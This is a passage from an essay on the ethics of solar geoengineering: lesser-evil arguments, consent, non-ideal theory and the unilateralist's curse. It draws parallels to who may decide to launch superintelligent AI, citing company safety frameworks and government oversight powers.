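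Preston (2011), in *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable*, replies that Gardiner mostly attacks a policy of doing only modest research, which very few advocates recommend. The Royal Society, for example, said in 2009 that governments should consider geoengineering only as part of a wider set of measures. Preston adds that there is less buck-passing if the people doing the research intend to use the results themselves. He is right about what advocates propose, but a government could still fund the research and neglect the other measures.

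### Doing the right thing and being marred by it

Even if geoengineering is the lesser evil, it may not follow that people should choose it. Immanuel Kant held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Most people disagree, but Gardiner points out that many of them would refuse to kill their own grandmother in cold blood to prevent some greater evil, and that this refusal does not seem irrational. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought a decent person would not even consider some acts.

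Gardiner extends this to planning. He imagines parents who reason that climate chaos may one day force their family to fight for food, that fighting would be better than starving, and that they should therefore take their children out of school and train them for combat. Most people would say the parents should be helping to prevent the chaos. The example is a good objection to preparing instead of preventing, but a much weaker one to a society doing both, because modest research does not take over people's lives as the parents' plan would.

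He then considers whether the right choice can leave a moral stain. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, the Nazis force a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and will kill both if she refuses. She saves her son and years later kills herself. Many readers think her only mistake was to blame herself. Others think her choice was defensible and her situation was not her fault, but the choice still marred her life.

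Gardiner calls such a choice a *marring evil*. It is justified as the lesser evil in a tragic situation, but it warrants a seriously negative judgement of the whole life of the person who makes it. Whether marring evils exist is controversial, and he does not try to prove that they do. If they do, geoengineering could be one, because those who chose it might harm innocent people who would otherwise have been safe.

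Forcing others into such a choice would then be a grave wrong in itself. The present generation could do this to its descendants, and high-emitting countries could do it to poorer ones. People who caused the emergency and then chose geoengineering would be in a worse moral position than Sophie, because someone else forced her choice on her.

### If the choice really is forced

Freiman argues that if people are forced to choose between catastrophic environmental harm and geoengineering that would do less harm, they ought to geoengineer. He rejects the idea that geoengineering might be unthinkable, because people need to know the risks of going without it before they can judge it. He answers the complaint that it would move risk from some people to others by citing deaths linked to wind and solar power and the side effects of smallpox vaccine, harms that few people think made clean energy or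 vaccination impermissible.

He also discusses an example from the philosopher Eric Mack, in which someone breaks into an empty cabin to avoid freezing to death. Breaking in is permissible, but the person owes the owner compensation. Similarly, a government might be allowed to cool the planet but owe compensation to the people it harmed.

Svoboda (2015), in *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*, doubts that a climate emergency could be a true moral dilemma, in which every option is wrong. If people only have duties they can fulfil, at least one option must be permissible. Treating every option as wrong would also leave people without guidance when they most need it, even if one option would kill far fewer people than the rest.

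One possible exception is a dilemma that people create for themselves. Someone who promises to meet two friends in different places at the same time will wrong one of them whatever happens, and is to blame for that. But Svoboda points out that those who face a climate emergency may not have caused it. They could be a later generation, a small island state with low emissions, or a coalition in which only some members are at fault. It would be strange to say that a coalition's joint programme was wrong for some members and right for others.

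Svoboda still finds something wrong with a "Satisfied Geoengineer", who helps to deploy the aerosols and feels no unease because it was the best option. He thinks this person should feel what Williams called agent-regret. A careful driver who kills a child who runs into the road has done nothing wrong, but we would think less of the driver for feeling no worse about it than a bystander would. People who deploy aerosols should likewise regret the harm they cause and the failures that made deployment necessary, even if they were right to act.

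This explains the moral stain without making the right choice impermissible. But regret alone is not enough, because it does not compensate anyone for a failed harvest, so Gardiner's point about debts still stands. Mack's cabin is a better model because the person who breaks in has to pay.

Preston also replies that humanity is already tarnished by its failure to cut emissions, and that geoengineering could be an attempt to make amends. These replies are only partly convincing because, as he accepts, people who have done one wrong can still do another.

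His other reply is stronger. Suppose the planet were warming just as dangerously from natural causes. Preston thinks that even most environmental ethicists, who usually oppose interfering with nature on this scale, would then allow geoengineering to prevent mass suffering, and that those who refused would be culpable for valuing natural processes above millions of lives. If so, it is hard to see why the victims should lose that protection because humans caused the warming. Human fault affects who should pay and who should feel ashamed, but not how much the victims need help.

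### What remains in dispute

Freiman's conditional claim is convincing, and Gardiner does not say that every lesser-evil argument must fail. But the claim does not show that anyone will ever be forced to choose, that geoengineering would then be less harmful, or how much to prepare now. Gardiner argues that someone can accept that a choice would be right in an imagined emergency and still reject a policy of preparing to make it.

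Whether a choice is forced also depends on who is choosing. A large country is not forced to geoengineer if it could cut its emissions quickly but prefers not to. A low-lying island state, however, may have no other way to protect its territory.

The lesser-evil argument also does not fit well with the most promising kind of programme, in which a government adds a few tenths of a degree of cooling while emissions fall. The government would start before any emergency, so it could not say that catastrophe was the only alternative. It would need a justification that applies without an emergency.

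### Justice when others do wrong

In *Geoengineering and Non-Ideal Theory*, Morrow and Svoboda (2016) look for such a justification in non-ideal theory, the part of political philosophy about what to do when some people fail to act justly. An act can be permissible because it protects people from injustice, even if a perfectly just world would have no use for it. For example, a just world would not need prisons, but that does not make punishment wrong in the actual world. Similarly, countries in a just world would have cut their emissions long ago and would not need geoengineering, but it could still be permissible in the actual world.

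Under the version of the theory that Morrow and Svoboda use, a policy must reduce a real injustice, such as the risks that emitters impose on poor people, and must be politically feasible and morally permissible. It is morally permissible if its harms and injustices are proportionate to the good it does and no feasible alternative would be better. For example, a programme that caused periodic droughts in some regions might be permissible if it gave several billion people time to adapt, but one that severely reduced rainfall in the Sahel to save North America and Western Europe some adaptation costs would not be.

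On one view, an alternative is feasible if a government would have a reasonable chance of achieving it by putting in as much effort as morality requires. Governments therefore cannot dismiss an alternative just because it is unpopular, and a rich country that has hardly tried to cut its emissions cannot claim that deep cuts are impossible.

Morrow and Svoboda find only weak support for solar geoengineering, because the programmes that are easiest to start are the hardest to justify. A powerful country or small coalition could act without waiting for everyone else, but it would exclude most of the people affected from the decision and would probably choose the climate that suited itself. Including everyone would be fairer but would make agreement much less likely. The programme would also need to be phased out gradually, which may be politically impossible if cooling removes the pressure to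 cut emissions.

They find stronger support for removing some carbon dioxide from the air alongside aggressive emission cuts. Removal reduces the cause of the warming, and most of its side effects stay local, so it does not require countries to agree on a global temperature.

The conflict between feasibility and fairness is serious but not absolute. A coalition that included many of the most vulnerable countries would be fairer than a few rich states acting alone, and easier to arrange than a worldwide agreement. Morrow and Svoboda also accept that growing climate damage could make a programme easier to justify, although the more unjustly a coalition ran the programme, the more good the programme would have to do.

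### Causing harm and allowing it

Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. A government that released aerosols would cause any droughts that resulted, whereas one that refused would seem only to allow deaths from heat. Suppose a programme would save 100 people and kill 40 others. Someone who considers a death they cause three times as bad as one they allow should refuse, because the 40 deaths would be as bad as allowing 120.

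But industrial societies caused much of the warming. If they also cause the 100 deaths, those deaths count as 300, and the same reasoning favours the programme. So the distinction between causing and allowing deaths is a poor excuse for high-emitting countries to do nothing. A country that has emitted little can't justify the programme this way, though it could appeal to self-defence.

However, someone who causes a danger may not use every means to end it. A surgeon who has poisoned five patients may not kill a sixth person and use the organs to save the five, even though the surgeon will otherwise have killed five people. Aerosol injection differs because it would not use anyone in this way, since the particles would cool the planet whether or not a drought followed.

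The doctrine of double effect holds that causing harm as a side effect is less blameworthy than intending it, as long as the aim is good, the means are acceptable, the harm is unintended, and the good is important enough to justify the harm. In *Carbon Emissions, Stratospheric Aerosol Injection, and Unintended Harms*, Preston (2017) uses the doctrine to compare blame for emissions with blame for aerosols. He imagines one well-meaning agent responsible for both, and assumes overwhelming evidence that the aerosols would do more good than harm.

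Preston argues that anyone releasing the aerosols would intend the cooling but not the droughts, just as nobody burned coal in order to warm the planet. The doctrine could therefore reduce the blame in both cases, though not remove it. Preston is replying to people who expect the aerosols to be more blameworthy, as many do, because someone would be changing the climate on purpose.

He then gives reasons why using the aerosols might be less blameworthy than burning fossil fuels. Emissions are already causing harm, while the harms of the aerosols are less certain. Preventing deaths from warming is also more urgent than most of what people gain from fossil fuels. Emissions that support luxury lack the strong defence available for those that lift people out of poverty. A government that used aerosols as a last resort would also be acting under a kind of duress, which usually reduces blame.

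The point about duress is the weakest, because Preston assumes that the agent who intervenes also caused the emissions. People who create their own emergency have much less claim to that excuse than people who find themselves in one. Uncertainty is also a limited defence, since a government that knows its programme will probably harm someone can't escape blame by saying it doesn't know whom.

Preston himself considers several objections. Deliberately controlling the climate might be wrong in itself, in which case the doctrine would not apply. Deep emission cuts might achieve the same result with less harm. The harm might also be too close to the aim to count as a side effect. The philosopher Philippa Foot made this point about cave explorers who blow up a companion stuck in the only exit and say they meant only to clear the way. The comparison with aerosols is imperfect, because the explosion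 clears the exit by destroying the person, whereas aerosols do not cool the climate by causing drought.

He concludes only that harm from a well-meant programme may be no more blameworthy than harm from continued emissions, and possibly less. He thinks this shows how serious the harm from emissions already is, and does not treat it as a reason to deploy aerosols.

The argument that emitters caused the harm that would follow from doing nothing is hard to apply to AI. AI developers did not cause ageing or disease, so they would be allowing deaths from these if they did not launch, but causing deaths if they launched and failed. They are more responsible for the dangers of a race between AI companies.

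### Warning of a danger while building it

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic began selling shares to the public, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They say the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first". They also say it has weakened its safety pledges while using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. They call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

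*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories include Nate Soares, who wants a global ban on advanced AI, and Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) associates Verdon with e/acc, a movement that wants faster technological progress. The signatories can agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its image without agreeing on what the company should do instead.

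Anthropic's stated reason for building advanced AI is a lesser-evil argument. The company believes that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, and that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Its critics reply, in effect, that the company, like the rivals it is racing, is helping to create the danger it cites as its justification.

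Neither position settles whether the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped, because that depends on how its rivals would respond, and the statement includes no estimate of their response. Anthropic's argument is also convenient for a company that raised more than $81 billion from its share sale, so it deserves the scrutiny Gardiner recommends. Profiting from an argument does not make it false, though. Amodei's call for laws to slow all the leading developers is more relevant evidence, because such laws could remove the emergency on which the company's argument depends. But the signatories accuse Anthropic of lobbying for self-serving regulation.

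## Who may take the risk on everyone's behalf

A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, while a government that releases aerosols or a company that launches a superintelligence risks the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it. The surgery analogy fails here even if the launch risk is below the break-even level, because favorable odds do not entitle anyone to risk other people's lives.

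### Why individual consent becomes a veto

Doctors need a patient's informed consent, meaning the patient understands the treatment and is free to refuse it. Sven Ove Hansson, who devised the example of the dying lake, argued in 2006 that this rule does not carry over to projects that affect many people. If everyone had to agree, each person would have a veto, and among eight billion people somebody would always object. Any weaker rule "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", so Hansson argues against calling it informed consent. Pak-Hang Wong took up the question in 2016 for geoengineering, where opting out is physically impossible because everyone shares one atmosphere.

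Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would halt technological progress. He instead proposes collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025 he wrote that nothing like this existed. He thinks AI companies need this consent even if they avoid catastrophe, because success would also disrupt the labour market and transform society. In his reply to Bostrom, whose paper does not discuss consent, Häggström asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

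No institution today could hold a global vote on whether to take such a risk. A US election gives a say to about 4% of the world's people, and China's leaders do not face competitive national elections. A global majority could outvote the people with the most to lose, and children and future generations would have no vote. Majority consent would still be far better than a decision by one company, but it would need some protection for minorities and someone to speak for those who cannot vote.

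Supporters of an intervention can reply that nobody consented to doing nothing either. People in Delhi never agreed to hotter summers, and nobody agreed to grow old. If every option required consent, none would be allowed, which is also Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle.

The argument that doing nothing also harms people without their consent is strongest for the climate, because emitters impose the warming on other people. Nobody imposes ageing, so someone who dies of old age has no complaint about consent. But a worldwide ban on superintelligence would take away a chance of a much longer life, without their consent, from people who would willingly accept the gamble. A lack of consent is therefore not enough to show that an intervention is wrong, but it does not allow a company to choose for everyone either. If people have agreed to neither path, they need a way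 to choose between them together.

### Why old and young people should want different launch dates

In Bostrom's timing model, old, sick and poor people should want an earlier launch than others. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. The age difference makes this gap much narrower than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can be more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

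Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, so Bostrom thinks they should favour launching sooner. The argument works only if old people count as worse off than young people, and he considers four ways of deciding whether they do.

| What makes someone badly off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | Old people | Earlier |
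| Having lived few years so far | Young people | Later |
| Having a short total lifespan | Mostly older people, in rich countries | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Dying before about 70 | Young people | Much later |

In rich countries, the third measure favours older people because today's children can expect decades of medical progress. People now aged about 80 have the shortest expected total lifespans. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the pattern.

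The choice of measure can change the best launch date considerably. Suppose half of all people have 10 years left and half have 60, and the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If everyone counts equally, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of 4.2 years. Doubling the weight of people with 10 years left shortens the wait to 2.4 years, and doubling the weight of people with 60 years left lengthens it to 6.8 years.

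Bostrom rejects both measures that favour the young. The first counts the years people have already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he does not think the child has the stronger claim to it. The second measure treats 70 years as a full life. He argues that extra years seem less valuable in old age because they now tend to bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, old people value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

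These are good reasons to value an old person's future, but all four measures rank people by how their lives would go without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead give the most weight to whoever ends up worst off. If a launch fails, a ten-year-old who dies has lived only ten years, and so ends up worse off than someone who is now 80 ever could. That version of the argument favours a later launch, so concern for the worse off does not clearly support launching sooner.

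### Who would gain from cooling

Geoengineering divides people more by where they live than by age. If people voted only on their own risk of dying from heat or cold, cooling would win by 65% to 35% on Harding and colleagues' central estimate, and many people in colder regions would have to accept a more dangerous climate.

Many people in hot, poor countries stand to gain from solar geoengineering, but not all of their governments have welcomed it. In 2023 African environment ministers called for a global agreement not to use it. Distrust is reasonable when the countries that caused most of the warming would probably run the programme. Some researchers in the Global South want to study the technology themselves, so that their governments can judge it without relying on rich countries.

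Public opinion only partly matches the ministers' position. Chad Baum and colleagues surveyed more than 30,000 people in 30 countries for *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies* (2024). People in the Global South were more supportive of these technologies and more hopeful about their benefits than people in the Global North. They were also more worried that the technologies would weaken emission cuts, and that solar geoengineering would divide the risks unfairly between rich and poor countries. Their support therefore seems to depend on who would be in charge, and is not consent to a programme run by a few powerful states.

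### What Americans think about AI

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults about superhuman AI, and 64% thought developers should not build it until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported the current course of fast, lightly regulated development.

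The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and it did not ask respondents to weigh the deaths that might occur during a delay. Someone with a fatal illness might answer differently after hearing Bostrom's case. Still, the result fits Häggström's guess that most people would refuse the gamble, and it is hard to read any of these figures as consent to the present course.

### The unilateralist's curse

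Even well-meaning decision-makers are likely to take too many risks if each can act alone. Suppose ten governments could each release aerosols, and the release would do more harm than good. If each government has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. With N actors who each have an independent probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

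*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares a government acting alone to a bidder winning an auction. The winning bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value, and the government that acts is the one that has most overestimated the benefits. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

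Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors share their evidence and reasoning, which may settle the disagreement, although people who know all the same facts can still disagree. Actors can also correct for their own optimism. A government that is alone in wanting to act should ask how good the intervention is likely to be, given that everyone else has judged it harmful. In one version of their model, if only one decision-maker is able to act, it should do so whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. If four are able to act, each should do so only if its estimate is larger than a typical error.

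Their remaining remedy is to let the group decide, following the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". An actor can obey existing law, call a vote or, if a vote is impossible, act only if it believes a majority would agree. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They resumed after participants at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines.

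The simplest rule for who should vote is to include everyone who could carry out the intervention, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that this may favour acting, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have developed the means. A vote among AI companies would have this problem, because anyone who considered superintelligence too dangerous to build would be unlikely to run a company building it. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the case for including everyone affected, and for excluding a country that plans to go ahead whatever the result.

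### The opposite danger of a single veto

Requiring everyone to agree creates the same problem in reverse. If each of ten governments has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing an intervention that would do more good than harm, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A rule between these extremes does much better, as the table shows for ten governments that are each right 90% of the time.

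| Governments that must agree | Chance that a harmful intervention goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial one is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Almost zero |
| 3 | 7% | Almost zero |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 8 | Almost zero | 7% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 65% |

If blocking a beneficial intervention only delays it, but a harmful one could end humanity, it makes sense to require eight votes instead of six. Starting a small aerosol programme that governments could phase out needs less agreement than building a superintelligence. The rules could also let a minority postpone a decision for a fixed time but not block it forever.

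The table assumes that governments make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed climate model, they would be wrong together 10% of the time under any voting rule. Countries therefore need their own experts and evidence, which is another reason to fund research in the Global South.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an online forum, objects that conformity has usually done more harm than independence. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands when most of them saw no need, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall. But history is a poor guide to extinction risks, because nobody would be left to record a failure. Semmelweis could also have stopped if he had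 been wrong, and Petrov prevented a catastrophic action rather than taking one. These examples support the freedom to dissent and refuse, but they do little to justify launching an irreversible intervention over everyone else's objections.

### Who could cool the planet

Few actors could cool the planet on their own by putting particles into the stratosphere, even though the particles are cheap. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, consider a programme that would cool the world by 1°C by 2050. It would need at least a hundred specialised aircraft and secure airbases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. They think only ten countries could develop the aircraft: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Private companies could also build the aircraft, but aerospace companies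 depend so heavily on their governments that they would be very unlikely to defy them.

A country would also have to withstand pressure from others. Horton and colleagues conclude that only the United States and China are powerful enough to run such a programme against strong opposition, and that either could probably stop any of the other eight. With two possible actors instead of ten, the chance of a mistaken launch in the earlier example falls from 65% to 19%. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also reports that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the world's temperature.

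This analysis is reassuring about a billionaire or a small state acting alone, but much less reassuring about the two superpowers. Horton and colleagues warn that a dispute between them over such a programme could be very dangerous. Lazard observes that states and companies increasingly seem to be pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage. The analysis also covers only large, rapid cooling, which Horton and colleagues do not consider sensible. A small programme might provoke less opposition, so more countries might be able to start one without being stopped. No African country is among the ten, although many Africans have a great deal at stake. Horton and colleagues want the United States and China to begin talks, and want other governments to ensure that the Global South has a real say.

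### Start-ups, public research and bans

Two start-ups have moved faster than governments. Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" and releases sulphur dioxide from balloons, in amounts far too small to affect the world's temperature. Mexico announced a ban on solar geoengineering experiments in 2023 after the company launched balloons there without permission. By December 2026 it had 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

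Stardust is better funded and more cautious in public. Its chief executive says it will not deploy its particles until governments authorise it, according to Heatmap News' *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*. That promise leaves open how many governments would have to agree. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company published its own safety guidelines in April 2026 because few rules exist. In May the company released six studies of its technology, which it plans to submit for peer review.

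Stardust's business plan is harder to reconcile with independent oversight. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* says the company wants government contracts to make the particles, disperse them and monitor them in the stratosphere. A company that earns money from a programme should not also be the one that checks whether it is safe. Stardust is seeking patents and has worked with a law firm to lobby the US government, according to DW. A sceptic quoted by DW thinks competition works well for products that are easy to test, but doubts that private money suits work where "the whole issue is trust".

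Public programmes can avoid this conflict of interest, but not all the distrust. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £57 million to the subject in 2025. It is funding 26 projects until 2029, including a few small outdoor experiments, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* notes that experiments visible to the public have met strong opposition. This opposition may tempt researchers to work more quietly, but secrecy would make consent even harder to obtain. The Reykjavik summit in October took place behind closed doors, and Heatmap News reports that the field remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

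Many US state legislatures considered bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or restrict outdoor geoengineering research and deployment, and Tennessee and Florida passed bans. Such laws can stop a release within the state, but they cannot keep out particles released elsewhere. International rules are also weak. Parties to the UN biodiversity convention agreed in 2010 to discourage large-scale geoengineering, but the decision is not binding and the United States is not a party.

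The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign by academics, calls on governments to promise not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents or deploy it. They would also oppose any move by international bodies to adopt it as policy. This would prevent reckless launches by the countries that joined. But it would also stop much of the research that could show whether a small programme would save lives, and might leave the technology to countries that refused to sign. A ban on deployment that expires unless countries renew it, with public research allowed in the meantime, would protect people from a mistaken launch without ruling out the technology permanently.

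There is still time to agree on rules. The GAO, the US government's spending watchdog, considers the technology for large-scale deployment immature and says researchers have done only a few outdoor experiments.

### Who decides about AI

AI companies already decide for themselves how much risk to impose. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI tested each new model for dangerous abilities in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. It rated each area from low to critical, and the highest rating determined whether OpenAI could release the model. Häggström says OpenAI's main competitors have similar policies.

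These policies are useful, but they are not consent. The company chooses the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the rules. It also profits from a release, so it is likely to err towards going ahead. If five developers could each launch a superintelligence, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe enough, the chance that at least one launched would be 41%. Commercial pressure would raise that figure.

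Governments have some power over these decisions. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate them, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one that poses a serious risk. China requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public. California passed a law in 2025 that required large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but not to get approval before a launch. The US government can restrict exports of advanced chips, and Amodei's pacing proposal would add the power to block risky training.

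Most of these powers apply when a company offers a model to the public. A superintelligence could become dangerous earlier, while its developers were still training it or using it inside the company. A government that wanted to decide on its citizens' behalf would need to know about plans for such a system before it was built and be able to stop the work.

As with aerosol injection, the United States and China have the most influence over what happens. An agreement between them could prevent many of the most dangerous launches and would be much easier to reach than a worldwide vote. But almost 80% of humanity lives in other countries. An agreement to wait would at least give those people time to gain a say, whereas if the two countries jointly decided to launch, they would be taking the risk for everyone else without asking.
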